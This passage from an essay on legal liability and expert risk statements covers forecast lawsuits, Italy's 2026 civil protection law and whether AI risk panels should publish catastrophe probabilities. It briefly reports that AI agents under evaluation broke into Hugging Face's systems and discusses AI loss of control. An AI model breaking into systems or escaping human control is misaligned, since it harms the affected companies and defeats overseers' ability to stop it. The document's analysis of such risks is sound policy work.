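Sometimes scientists leave out a number because they do not have a good one. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on how to model the danger or on which past cases are similar enough to estimate a rate from. For example, nobody has observed the West Antarctic ice sheet collapse, so scientists have no record of past cases like the thousands of aftershocks that seismologists can count.

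The authors of the IPCC's 2007 report faced this problem. Parts of the ice sheet were changing much faster than their models had simulated. According to Brysse and colleagues, they had at least four options:

- publish the models' results with a warning that the models were unreliable
- give several rough estimates made by simpler methods
- present their sea-level figures as a probable minimum
- leave out any future acceleration in the flow of ice

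They chose the last and projected a rise of 18–59 cm by 2100, noting what was missing. Several of them later said that this was the best judgment possible at the time. That is a serious defence, because they knew that the models were wrong and other scientists were only beginning to publish alternatives. Any number for the missing ice might have looked far more solid than it was.

Leaving out a risk can have the same effect as setting it to zero. A coastal planner who reads "18–59 cm" will probably treat 59 cm as the worst case, despite the note. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Calling the range a probable minimum would have warned the planner that the true figure could exceed 59 cm, and it would have required no new model.

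A wide range can also be enough to act on. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the chance of a disaster is above 1%, and a panel's estimates run from 2% to 30%. The experts disagree by a factor of fifteen, but all their estimates are high enough to justify the precaution. Writing only that "a disaster cannot be excluded" would hide that agreement. If the estimates ran from 0.1% to 30%, they would not settle whether to take the precaution, but the reader would learn how much the experts disagreed and could ask why.

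Scientists have published such ranges with very little evidence, as GNS Science did after the Kaikōura earthquake. The IPCC's 2013 report similarly gave ranges for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, calling 1.5–4.5°C likely, less than 1°C extremely unlikely and more than 6°C very unlikely. These estimates leave much uncertain but still rule out a good deal. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues note that many researchers want the IPCC to collect individual experts' estimates formally, so that the published result includes their disagreement.

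Asking more experts does not help if they are all missing the same thing. Schmidt points out that nobody predicted the Antarctic ozone hole, because scientists knew the relevant chemistry in theory but had not thought it important enough to include. If surveyed beforehand, they might have given similar estimates that were badly wrong. A panel can partly guard against this by listing what its estimates leave out.

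If an expert thinks a risk could be anywhere from almost zero to 90%, it is better to say that she has no estimate, as the Japanese committee does with its Rank X, and to explain why.

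## Legal shields for people who state risks

A legal shield can get risk assessors to state a number only if fear of the law was stopping them. It would not have helped Sherman Kent's colleagues, who disagreed about the odds of an invasion, or the IPCC authors whose confidence level was dropped in a negotiation between governments. It is more likely to help Italian seismologists, who calculate probabilities every night but keep them from the public. In November 2026 Italy gave civil protection workers a partial shield against prosecution. The United States has for decades had a shield that protects the government from claims for damages.

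### Government immunity and the drowned fishermen

At noon on 21 November 1980, two lobster boats, the *Fairwind* and the *Sea Fever*, left Hyannis, Massachusetts, for Georges Bank, a fishing ground in the Atlantic. The National Weather Service had forecast good weather. By the time it issued a gale warning at five the next morning, the boats were already in the gale and could not turn back. The wind rose above 70 knots. The *Fairwind* sank and three of its crew drowned, and the storm swept another man off the *Sea Fever*.

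A government buoy on Georges Bank had been giving erratic wind readings since September, so the national weather centre had stopped passing them to forecasters. Two possible replacements had drifted away, and the agency decided to wait until January for a new buoy.

The men's families sued. In *Brown v. United States*, trial judge Tauro (1984) ruled that the government had been negligent, and he later awarded the families more than $1.25 million. He reasoned that fishermen had come to rely on the forecasts, so the government had to take reasonable care of the system that produced them.

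Nobody can sue the US federal government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many kinds of negligence. Its discretionary-function exception rules out claims over choices that the law leaves to an agency's judgment, even if the agency judged badly. Its misrepresentation exception rules out claims that the government gave someone false information.

The appeals court overturned the award using the first exception, even though the families had sued under a maritime statute. In *Brown v. United States*, Aldrich (1986) held that Congress and the weather service could decide how much to spend on buoys, computers and staff without a judge second-guessing them. He called a weather forecast "a classic example of a prediction of indeterminate reliability". If even a few disappointed users found an expert to say the government should have done better, he wrote,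 the cost to the taxpayer would be intolerable.

Aldrich distinguished the forecast from a false statement of fact. In an earlier case, the Coast Guard had let a lighthouse go dark while an official list still advertised it, and the Supreme Court held that the government owed sailors due care. The fishermen, by contrast, had relied on a prediction, and nobody had told them that the buoy was working. By this reasoning, an agency that publishes "a 5% chance of a storm" faces much less risk of liability than one that wrongly reports a working buoy.

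The appeals court did not decide whether the misrepresentation exception also applied. Tauro had rejected that defence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, which successfully urged the Supreme Court not to take the case. Klein's *Someone to Blame* (2003) says that courts usually treat lawsuits over federal forecasts as challenges to an agency's discretion, complaints of misrepresentation, or both. Judges have also applied the discretionary-function exception where the weather service gave no warning. The US Department of Justice's *United States Aviation Underwriters Inc. v. United States* cites one such ruling, from 2001, about dangerous currents off a beach.

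The same immunity that protects an honest mistake in a forecast also protects a decision not to mention a known weakness behind it. The families argued that the government should at least have announced that it was no longer using the buoy's wind data. Aldrich replied that the government had a policy of not reporting such details and that courts could not review that policy.

These exceptions protect the federal government against claims for damages. A separate 1988 law generally stops people from suing individual federal employees. None of these protections prevents criminal charges or dismissal, and none covers state agencies or private companies. Stanley Changnon of the Illinois State Water Survey told Klein that his agency had been advised to "stay away" from weather predictions because the state's lawyers worried about liability. This is a rare first-hand account of legal fear suppressing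 forecasts, and it led the agency to withhold entire forecasts, not just the numbers in them.

Private forecasters have done well in court without immunity. After a man drowned on a boating trip in Florida in 1997, his estate sued The Weather Channel for $10 million because its forecast had not mentioned bad weather. The court dismissed the case, partly because a broadcaster does not owe a duty of care to everyone who watches. Forecasters hired by a particular client have less reason to feel safe because they owe that client such a duty.

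American agencies publish many numerical forecasts under these rules, including the chance of rain and the USGS's aftershock probabilities. Immunity may make it easier for an American agency to publish a number, but it protects a vague forecast equally well. American intelligence analysts work for the same government, and they still preferred "serious possibility" to a percentage. GNS Science in New Zealand kept publishing earthquake probabilities while it faced criminal charges over Whakaari. Weather forecasters also find out every day how well they did, which gives them a reason to use numbers regardless of the law.

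### Why indemnity does not help against criminal charges

An employer can indemnify an assessor by promising to pay any damages and legal fees she incurs through her work, or by buying insurance that does so. This protects her savings and leaves the victims with somebody who can pay them.

Insurance cannot do much about a prosecution. An insurer can pay for a good lawyer, but it cannot spare a convicted expert prison or a ban from public office, or give back the years she spends as a defendant. In the L'Aquila case, the Italian state was liable for compensation, but De Bernardinis still had a manslaughter conviction. Generous insurance from an AI company or a weather agency therefore covers only civil liability and will do little to reassure experts who fear prison.

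Italian prosecutors must pursue any apparent crime, so a minister who wants scientists to speak freely cannot promise that nobody will prosecute them. Under Article 40 of the criminal code, an official with a duty to prevent harm from a flood can face the same charge for saying nothing as for giving false reassurance. Only a change in the law can reduce the risk of prosecution.

### Doctors, tsunami alerts and written protocols

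Italy changed the law for doctors first. Under Article 2236 of the civil code, a professional facing an especially difficult technical problem owes damages only for gross negligence, meaning an unusually serious lack of care. Criminal judges can use the same idea as a guide. Valbonesi, Amato and Cerase (2019), a criminal lawyer and two INGV researchers, explain in *The INGV Tsunami Alert Centre* that Parliament went further for doctors because lawsuits had multiplied and it wanted to limit defensive medicine.

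A law of 8 November 2012, seventeen days after the first L'Aquila verdict, freed health workers from criminal liability for slight negligence if they had followed accredited guidelines. A 2017 law set up an official process for collecting and validating those guidelines. The L'Aquila defence asked the Supreme Court to extend the 2012 rule to other people who manage risks, but Valbonesi and colleagues conclude that neither reform applies outside medicine.

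Somebody still has to decide when negligence is gross. In a 2013 medical case, the Supreme Court listed four things to consider:

- how far the person departed from the rule they should have followed
- how well equipped they were to deal with the risk
- whether they had a good reason, such as urgency
- how predictable the harm was

A gross-negligence threshold protects people who make ordinary mistakes but still allows claims over the mistakes that look worst. Hindsight makes harm seem more predictable, so an ordinary mistake could look grossly negligent after a disaster.

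Assessors can reduce this uncertainty by writing down in advance what due care requires. INGV's tsunami centre has to send its first alert to the Civil Protection Department within 14 minutes. Its staff use a table that converts an earthquake's magnitude, depth and distance from the coast into an alert level. An international committee approved the table in 2016. If a wave is larger than the alert suggested, the operator on duty can show that she followed the table.

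This protection has limits. A judge can decide that the protocol was out of date or did not suit the case. An operator who realises that it does not fit has a duty to depart from it, so she must still use her own judgment. INGV also writes the rules by which a court would judge its own staff, so Valbonesi and colleagues want outside scientists to approve them. They also want the documents to state what science does not yet know, which could help a defendant.

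A protocol can prescribe wording as well as procedure. The tsunami operator has little room to be vague, because she has to send the alert level given in the table. Of the shields described here, a protocol is the most direct way to make people more explicit.

### Italy's 2026 law

The 2018 Civil Protection Code set out who does what, including the functions of regions and municipalities (Servizio Studi del Senato e della Camera, *Disposizioni in materia di protezione civile*, 2026). It did not create an exemption like the one for doctors, but it gives judges a clearer list of duties, which can help a scientist whose job did not include informing the public and hurt a mayor whose job did.

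ANSA's *verso norma a tutela sindaci in attivita protezione civile* (2025) reported that Italian ministers began working in April 2025 on a law to extend protections already announced for the police to mayors and public officials. The regions and the association of municipalities supported the bill in March 2026, though the municipalities wanted to reword the article on liability, according to the Conferenza Unificata (2026), where national and local governments meet. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ddl protezione civile* reports that Nello Musumeci, the civil protection minister, said the aim was to restore peace of mind without excusing anyone from acting carefully.

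*Disposizioni in materia di protezione civile* (Camera dei deputati, 2026) contains the text the Senate passed on 4 August. That text has three main parts that matter for risk statements.

Under the law, authorities, staff and volunteers cannot be punished for crimes of negligence if they followed official guidelines, or good practice where no guidelines exist, and if those guidelines or practices suited the particular case. The government has a year after the law takes effect to write the guidelines.

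Second, volunteers are liable only for gross negligence in all their civil protection work, while authorities and staff get this protection only for urgent measures to manage an emergency. It is unclear whether a forecaster who writes a bulletin when there is no emergency qualifies.

Third, a judge assessing negligence has to consider the scientific uncertainty, the predictability of the event, the limits of the data and each person's role. In effect, this writes into law much of what the L'Aquila appeal judges did when they distinguished the scientists' responsibility from De Bernardinis's.

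The law covers everyone who belongs to the national service's "operational structures." INGV is one of these under the 2018 code, so its seismologists appear to be protected. The text does not name the Major Risks Commission, whose members' convictions started the debate, so a university professor who sits on it might have to argue that she qualifies.

The law also provides for legal cover for regional and local staff in civil and criminal proceedings, but requires that this not increase public spending. Forecasters can still be investigated, because prosecutors have to find out whether they followed the guidelines and whether the guidelines suited the case. Convictions were rare even before the reform, so protection that leaves investigations in place may not reassure many forecasters.

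Italy's Parliament gave final approval to the civil protection law on 21 October 2026. President Sergio Mattarella signed it but also wrote to Parliament and the prime minister about it, as Italpress' *Mattarella promulga la legge sulla Protezione Civile e scrive a Meloni* (2026) reported on 12 November. Sky TG24's *Legge su protezione civile, Mattarella firma ma muove rilievi* (2026) says he worried that separate exemptions for each profession would lead others to ask for the same. He wanted one coherent set of principles. His worry was reasonable, because doctors, police and civil protection staff had each received an exemption by then. Giornale di Brescia's *Scudo penale alla Protezione civile* (2026) quotes a reaction from within civil protection: "We don't want to be a privileged category."

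### Which shield would have covered the glass of wine

A good legal shield should probably give De Bernardinis's "no danger" interview at L'Aquila no protection, or at least less than it gives an honest estimate.

| Shield | Would it have covered the interview? |
|---|---|
| American-style immunity | Probably, against claims for damages from the state, but not against prosecution |
| Indemnity | It would have paid damages and lawyers, but left the conviction |
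| Gross-negligence threshold | Doubtful |
| Good-faith defence | Probably, if he believed what he said |
| Protocol | Only if it had allowed officials to reassure people before consulting the experts |
| Italy's 2026 law | Probably not |

It is unclear whether American law would have shielded De Bernardinis, because he mixed a prediction with a false claim about how earthquakes work. Aldrich's reasoning protects the prediction better than the claim. The misrepresentation exception might cover the claim, but Tauro's ruling shows that judges can disagree about the exception's scope.

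Three of the Supreme Court's four factors count against De Bernardinis on gross negligence. He spoke before hearing from the experts, on a subject outside his own field, and nothing forced him to give the interview that early. The fourth favors him because nobody could have predicted the earthquake. Under the 2026 law, the question of gross negligence might not arise, because there was not yet an emergency to manage. He would have had to show that he followed good practice.

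A good-faith defence excuses people who honestly believed what they said. American securities law is similar in that investors must prove managers knew a forecast was false. But a defence that depends only on sincerity gives officials a perverse incentive not to check their beliefs. De Bernardinis could more easily claim to have believed the energy theory because he had not yet asked anyone who knew better.

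### Dividing the science from the decision

A government can narrow what each person has to answer for instead of protecting people from the consequences of what they say. Under this approach, scientists give a probability and officials decide what to do about it.

Suppose a town agrees in advance to open its shelters whenever the weekly chance of a damaging earthquake reaches 0.5%. A seismologist reports 0.3%, the shelters stay closed, and an earthquake hits. A court can ask the seismologist whether she calculated the 0.3% properly and the mayor whether 0.5% was a reasonable threshold given the costs, but neither has to defend the other's work. Jordan's commission recommended thresholds of this kind for Italy in 2009.

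The division makes risk statements more explicit for residents only if the scientists publish the probability. Otherwise it can produce the present Italian arrangement, in which officials receive the numbers and residents hear only what the officials decide. The division also does not deal with an official who misreports the science. The scientists would need a duty to correct him in public and protection when they do so, or they will have good reason to stay silent.

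Sometimes there is no time for one person to state the risk and another to decide what to do about it. A tsunami operator with 14 minutes cannot give a mayor a probability and wait for him to weigh it, so the officials have to decide beforehand by agreeing to the table she will use.

Another proposal is to borrow "just culture" from aviation. A 2014 European Union regulation on reporting aviation incidents defines this as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for decisions consistent with their experience and training, but also does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Pilots and controllers can then report mistakes before those mistakes cause deaths. Similarly, a forecaster could admit, without ending her career, that she had ignored a model that turned out to be right, and her colleagues could learn from it.

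Just culture would probably improve forecasts more than it changed their wording. It also depends on prosecutors. An Italian employer can promise not to discipline a forecaster, but if people died, a prosecutor might have to use her frank report as evidence. Just culture would need a law that keeps safety reviews separate from criminal cases to work after a fatal flood.

### Objections to shields

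Legal shields can leave victims without a remedy. The fishermen's families ended up with nothing, although one judge had found that a repaired buoy could have saved the men. Kohn reports in *Risking the Wind* that their lawyer, Michael Latti, argued that the government had encouraged fishermen to rely on a forecast based on buoys and then left one of the key buoys broken. Latti did not think the case was about a botched prediction.

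Italian families may depend on criminal trials even more. Valbonesi writes in *Between Necessity and Legal Responsibility* (2021) that courts often impose mild, suspended sentences that still secure compensation for victims. If so, some convictions serve partly to compensate bereaved people.

A public fund could compensate victims without anyone having to be found guilty. This would be fairer to the victims too, since their compensation would no longer depend on finding an official who said the wrong thing. It would cost more, because it would also pay the families of people who died even though everyone had done their job. To learn what happened, the families would still need an inquiry that could make officials answer questions.

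Shields might also make people careless. Lawyers who bring negligence claims often argue that liability keeps professionals careful, and there is some support for this in Italy. CIMA Research Foundation's *Civil Protection and responsibility* describes how the foundation worked with regional warning centres to revise their procedures in line with important court rulings. The foundation presents this as learning from the law instead of fearing it, but the rulings would not exist if the cases had not been brought.

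Liability can also lead an agency to provide less. Aldrich gave the example of a Coast Guard official who can afford only one buoy to mark a wreck that needs three. If placing one buoy exposes the government to heavy damages and placing none does not, he may "play it safe" and place none. The Illinois lawyers gave similar advice about forecasts. A shield for people who follow a good protocol seems a reasonable compromise, because it keeps the pressure to be careful and removes some of the reason to do nothing.

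The objection about false reassurance is harder to answer for broad immunity than for the other shields, because immunity protects "there is no danger" and "about 1%" equally. The table below gives the expected penalty for the seismologist in the worked example under different shields. The assumptions are that indemnity halves the penalty for a missed event, that a gross-negligence threshold cuts the risk of liability by 90% for everything except baseless reassurance, and that the protocol requires a documented number, which makes a vague sentence as risky as a number would be without a shield.

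| Statement | No shield | Indemnity | Immunity for missed events | Gross-negligence threshold | Protocol requiring a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no danger" | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| "About 1%" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "Cannot be excluded" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Alarm | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.97 |

With indemnity or a gross-negligence threshold, the vague sentence is still the legally safest choice. Immunity removes the legal reason to prefer it, but also the legal reason to avoid false reassurance. Only the protocol makes giving the honest number the safest choice. The figures are invented, but whatever the figures, a shield that covers every statement equally gives no one a legal reason to choose the clearer one.

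A protocol could require a bad number. Changnon recommended probabilities as protection for forecasters as well as users. Michael Smith, who ran the forecasting company WeatherData, replied that probabilities help users only if a long enough record shows that events forecast at 40% happen about four times in ten. Otherwise, he thought, forecasters are just using them to protect themselves. A legal shield for assessors who give numbers should therefore also require them to publish their methods and any past results.

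### Whether any shield has made public warnings more explicit

No study appears to show that officials or scientists stated public risks more explicitly after a legal shield came into force. The closest evidence is that American companies made more forecasts after Congress shielded them in 1995, but company managers differ from public scientists in too many ways for this to settle the question.

Researchers have not used *Brown* to test whether liability affects what forecasters publish. For almost 17 months, from Tauro's ruling in December 1984 until the appeal in May 1986, American marine forecasters worked under a judgment that held the government liable for a missed storm. If liability had an effect, their storm warnings should have become more frequent or more guarded in that period and then changed back. Researchers could check this by comparing archived forecasts with the weather that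 followed.

Italy's new law could provide better evidence. The minister must report to Parliament on the law every two years, and the reports could include the number of alerts, the share that proved false and the number of bulletins that gave a probability. It would be especially informative if INGV made its weekly earthquake forecasts public once the guidelines were in place. But if the guidelines do not mention publishing probabilities, the scientists will have little new protection when they publish them.

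## Whether AI risk panels should publish catastrophe probabilities, and with what protection

Two international expert panels provide governments with assessments of AI risks. Both describe the danger of losing control of AI but give no probability for it. Members of one panel already have strong legal immunity, so fear of legal liability is unlikely to be the main reason.

### What the two panels publish

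The older panel began work after world leaders met at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to its latest report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). According to its summary, governments wanted a clear understanding of AI risks so that institutions could act in proportion to "their severity and likelihood".

Bengio and colleagues tell readers much more about the severity of loss of control than about its likelihood. They use the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly", which they attribute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend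 to behave and where people will deploy it. They also say the field lacks detailed threat modelling and estimates of uncertainty.

The International AI Safety Report does publish numbers about the speed of AI progress. In a pilot study it describes, forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists skilled at prediction. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the report, writes in the foreword that the new forecasts should help policymakers understand the range of outcomes "despite the uncertainty involved". The same reason would apply to publishing a forecast of catastrophe.

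The other panel, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, has 40 members, and Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Both statements are as vague as the warning in Anthropic's share filing. Like the first panel, the UN panel quotes numerical forecasts on less frightening subjects, such as a median forecast for American productivity growth of about 1.2% a year by 2030, or nearly 2% if AI advances rapidly.

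In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded with a special brief in September. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief "does not predict severe loss of control", but it also doesn't treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This is a sensible warning against a common mistake, but a minister can't tell from the brief whether the panel's members think the chance of severe loss of control is 0.1% or 30%.

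Neither panel mentions liability when it explains what it does not know. This is weak evidence that liability did not influence their wording, since a panel that had softened a sentence on legal advice would have little reason to say so. Both reports carry disclaimers, but the UN panel's is largely about not speaking for governments or taking sides on national borders, which suggests diplomatic caution more than fear of a lawsuit.

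The UN panel also had practical reasons to avoid an estimate. It first met in March 2026 and had about three months to cover seven subjects, with only one meeting in person. Its members needed broad agreement on the text. But New Zealand's earthquake experts collected their estimates after Kaikōura within a day, so the UN panel could probably have found time to produce a rough range if it had wanted one.

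### Who could take a panel member to court

Suppose a panel says there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe within five years, and an attack that depends on AI then kills thousands of people. Bereaved families might sue the panel for negligence, or a prosecutor might bring manslaughter charges. If the panel says 30% and nothing happens, an AI company might blame the panel for lost business.

Criticizing a company by name is legally riskier than publishing a general probability of catastrophe, because the company would have a much better claim if the criticism were false. The UN panel took that risk in its September brief about an incident at a named company, where it concluded that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked".

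The UN panel's members have legal protection if they take this risk. According to the preliminary report, they are "experts on mission", a legal category with immunity under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. Section 22 of the convention protects such experts from arrest. It also gives them immunity from "legal process of every kind" for what they say, write or do in the course of their mission. The immunity covers prosecutions as well as lawsuits, and it lasts after the mission ends.

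The International Court of Justice has interpreted section 22 twice. The first case, in 1989, concerned Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian expert whose government had kept him from travelling to present his work to a UN human rights body. The court advised that section 22 protects experts who are not UN staff, whether or not they travel, and that it generally protects them against their own governments too. The latter protection matters to a panel whose members mostly live and work in their home countries.

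The 1999 opinion applies more closely to risk statements. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the UN on the independence of judges, had criticized Malaysian court cases in a magazine interview, and companies sued him there for defamation. The court advised that he was immune for what he said in the interview. It added that national courts should accept the Secretary-General's view that an expert was acting on a mission unless they have the most compelling reasons not to. An AI panel member who explains the panel's estimate to a journalist would therefore probably be immune, at least in countries that have joined the convention.

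A member who gives a personal estimate on a podcast might not be immune, because the immunity is tied to the mission and a court could question whether the podcast was part of it. The Secretary-General must also waive an expert's immunity if it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. A member who had taken a bribe to lower an estimate would probably not be protected. Immunity also does not stop an employer from declining to renew a contract, which may worry a scientist who works at an AI company or depends on its funding more than the courts do.

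The front matter of the International AI Safety Report mentions no equivalent treaty protection for contributors. The British government owns the copyright, and the UK AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The writers work mainly for universities and non-profits in several countries. The disclaimer gives Bengio "ultimate responsibility" for the report but does not mention indemnity for him or anyone else. A family seeking damages would probably prefer to sue a government or a university, which could afford to pay. A prosecutor would need to charge individuals, and might find it hard to bring a foreign professor to trial.

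Companies that develop AI face a different rule under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. The act forbids developers of the models that require the most computing power to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage it. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

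SB 53 does not bind scientific panels, because they do not develop models. A panel member who works for a developer would have to be careful when speaking on the company's behalf, but the law is not aimed at personal scientific opinions. It also exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were "reasonable under the circumstances". A reassuring statement that the developer had not checked would probably not count as reasonable.

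### How an AI catastrophe differs from an earthquake

Most of the evidence about scientists' fear of liability comes from natural hazards. An AI catastrophe is much harder to forecast than an earthquake, but victims would also find it harder to hold the forecaster liable.

| | Earthquakes | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Many thousands on record | None on the scale that worries the panels |
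| Time needed to test forecasts | Weeks to years | Decades for the catastrophe itself, months for warning signs |
| Likely victims | Residents of a known area | People anywhere, possibly everyone |
| Who acts on the forecast | Residents as well as officials | Mainly governments and companies |

With no past AI catastrophes, simple methods for estimating a rate can give almost any answer. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, estimates the chance of an event in the next year as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where s is the number of past years with such an event and n is the number of years on record. If the record starts with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, there have been four years without a catastrophe, so the rule gives one in six, or 17%. If it starts in 1956, when researchers held the first workshop on artificial intelligence, there have been 70 years and the rule gives 1.4%. Neither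 figure is trustworthy, so a panel has to rely on its members' judgment much more than seismologists do when they forecast aftershocks.

It would also take a very long time to find out whose judgment was good. Ten years would pass without a catastrophe 90% of the time if the true chance were 1% a year, and 60% of the time if it were 5% a year. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower estimate by odds of only about three to two.

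Forecasts of AI's capabilities are much easier to check than catastrophe probabilities. Bengio and colleagues reported that experts expected AI to reach 75% on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2030. By July 2026 the UN panel was reporting a top score of 88% on a version of the test that includes harder problems. Readers could see within months that the experts had expected too little, although one forecast cannot discredit a method. If Bengio and colleagues had written only that AI's mathematics might improve considerably, readers could not have used the result to judge the forecast.

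The largest legal difference from the L'Aquila case is reliance. Residents of L'Aquila could go outside after a tremor, but ordinary people could take no similar precaution if humans lost control of AI. A bereaved family would probably have to show that a government had read the panel's estimate, that it would have regulated AI more strictly if the estimate had been higher, and that the stricter rules would have prevented the deaths. That would be much harder to prove than why someone in L'Aquila had stayed indoors.

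Under the model of legal costs described earlier, an expert would face no legal costs for failing to warn of extinction, because if AI killed everyone, there would be no court to hear a claim. She could face them only for a false alarm. A purely self-interested expert would therefore have a legal reason to understate the chance of extinction, even if she had a reason to overstate the chance of a disaster that killed ten thousand people. Most experts presumably have better reasons to care about extinction, but a panel should ask about the two events separately.

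### The argument against publishing

People who think that panels should leave numbers out because of the law could argue as follows:

- Panel members can be sued or prosecuted over their estimates.
- This leads them to give numbers they do not believe.
- A distorted number is worse than no number.

Section 22 largely protects members of the UN panel from liability. Contributors to the International AI Safety Report are more exposed, but even they would be difficult to hold liable, for the reasons above. Their fear of liability may matter more than their actual risk, as it seems to for radiologists.

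The concern that fear of liability would distort the numbers is harder to dismiss, though nobody has measured this on an AI panel. The best evidence comes from company managers who had been sued by shareholders, whereas no member of either AI panel is known to have been sued over an estimate. Those managers became less precise but no less accurate, which gives more reason to worry about missing or very wide estimates than about false ones.

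A panel can limit the damage from a few exaggerated answers by publishing the median. Suppose all 40 members believe the chance is 2%, but ten of them say 20% to protect themselves. The mean rises to 6.5%, while the median stays at 2%.

The median helps less when members refuse to answer. Those with low estimates have the most reason to keep quiet, because their estimates are the most likely to embarrass them after a catastrophe. Suppose 20 members think the chance is 0.5% and 20 think it is 10%. The median is halfway between, at 5.25%. If ten of the members with low estimates decline to answer, the median rises to 10%, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. A panel should therefore say how many members declined and ask them why.

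A distorted number can be better or worse than none, depending on what people would believe without it. Suppose a government should pay for a precaution if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. If the experts believe the chance is 3% and publish 6%, the government still makes the right decision. If they believe it is 0.5% and publish 2%, the government wastes money. Without a number, each minister has to guess what "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" means. Sherman Kent's colleagues could not agree on what their own phrase meant, and ministers who had no part in the drafting are unlikely to agree either.

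A more serious argument for withholding the number has little to do with the law. An official UN figure would have unusual authority. Newspapers would repeat it without the range, companies and campaigners would quote it for years, and policymakers might stop reading the reasoning behind it. If the panel's members had no good basis for the figure, this attention could do more harm than a vague phrase that nobody takes as a measurement. This is a good reason to publish the spread of opinion prominently and to let members say they have no estimate, but a weaker reason to withhold the other members' estimates, particularly when individual experts and company executives already give their own in public.

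Leaving out the number might not even protect the panel. It did not protect the L'Aquila experts at their first trial.

The AI panels' wording is legally safer than the wording at L'Aquila, though, because it warns of danger. After a catastrophe, the UN panel could say that it had warned of "catastrophic outcomes", and if none comes, nobody can say that it was wrong. Publishing 0.5% would probably expose the panel to more liability than that phrase does, while publishing 20% might not. The law may therefore give panels some reason to prefer alarming but vague words to a low number. This incentive is worst for readers if the true risk is small, because they would then never learn that from the people best placed to tell them.

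### The argument for a legal shield

Supporters of a liability shield could argue that panels leave probabilities out of their reports for fear of being sued, that they would include them if protected, and that the public would gain more from the numbers than it would lose by being unable to sue.

The UN panel is the best available test of whether legal immunity would lead risk assessors to publish probabilities of catastrophe. Its members have had immunity since they were appointed, yet they described catastrophe only in words. The International AI Safety Report, which mentions no such immunity for its contributors, describes loss of control in much the same way. Bengio helps lead both the panel and the report, so a difference in leadership is not masking an effect of immunity.

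Two panels are a very small sample. The UN panel was new and in a hurry, its members come from 40 different backgrounds, and some of them may not know how far their immunity extends. Bengio's presence on both panels might also explain the similar wording. But if liability were the main obstacle, the immune panel would probably be at least somewhat more willing to give numbers about catastrophe. Both panels cite poor evidence and wide disagreement as their reasons, and these would remain under any legal protection.

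Protecting panel members from liability would probably reduce their accountability only slightly. Courts are unlikely to hold an AI panel liable anyway, and members gain little from misleading the public unless they have a financial interest in AI. They would also remain accountable in other ways. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members for three years, and UN regulations govern their conduct. Governments could decline to reappoint a member who concealed a conflict of interest, and other scientists could criticize a bad estimate as soon as it appeared.

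For the UN panel, it would be hard to justify any further immunity.

 

It would help more to confirm in writing that estimating the chance of catastrophe is part of the members' mission, so that section 22 clearly covers both the estimates and interviews about them.

Contributors to the International AI Safety Report have a better case for new protection. The governments behind it could promise to pay the legal costs and damages of anyone who gave an estimate in good faith and on reasonable grounds, in line with the exception in SB 53. They could also require contributors to record their reasoning, so that the promise would not cover careless reassurance. The promise would cost very little if nobody sued, which seems likely. It could not prevent a prosecution, but it might persuade a nervous contributor to give an estimate.

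### Ways to publish a probability without full immunity

A panel has to define an event before it can ask for its probability, and the two panels define loss of control differently. For Bengio and colleagues, control must be extremely costly or impossible to regain. The UN panel's September brief uses the term when humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The Hugging Face break-in might have met the UN panel's definition for a while, but it does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition, because people stopped it. An expert could honestly give a probability of 90% for one definition and 2% for the other.

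News coverage adds to the confusion. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reports in its headline that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but its summary gives a 20% chance that, within five years, AI "could" do something catastrophic that harms humanity or kills a million people. The share of experts who think something is possible is very different from the probability they give it. "Harms humanity" could also cover outcomes far worse or far milder than a million deaths. A panel can't prevent bad headlines, but it can state the event, the period and the probability together in one sentence.

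Once a panel has defined the event, it could collect estimates by the Delphi method, which Bengio and colleagues list among the tools for analysing AI risk. Experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. They can correct misunderstandings without having to defend a position in front of colleagues. Delphi usually aims for consensus, which is a drawback here. If half the members think the chance is 0.1% and half think it is 20%, a compromise of 5% would match nobody's view. The panel should publish the final spread of estimates, even if it is embarrassingly wide.

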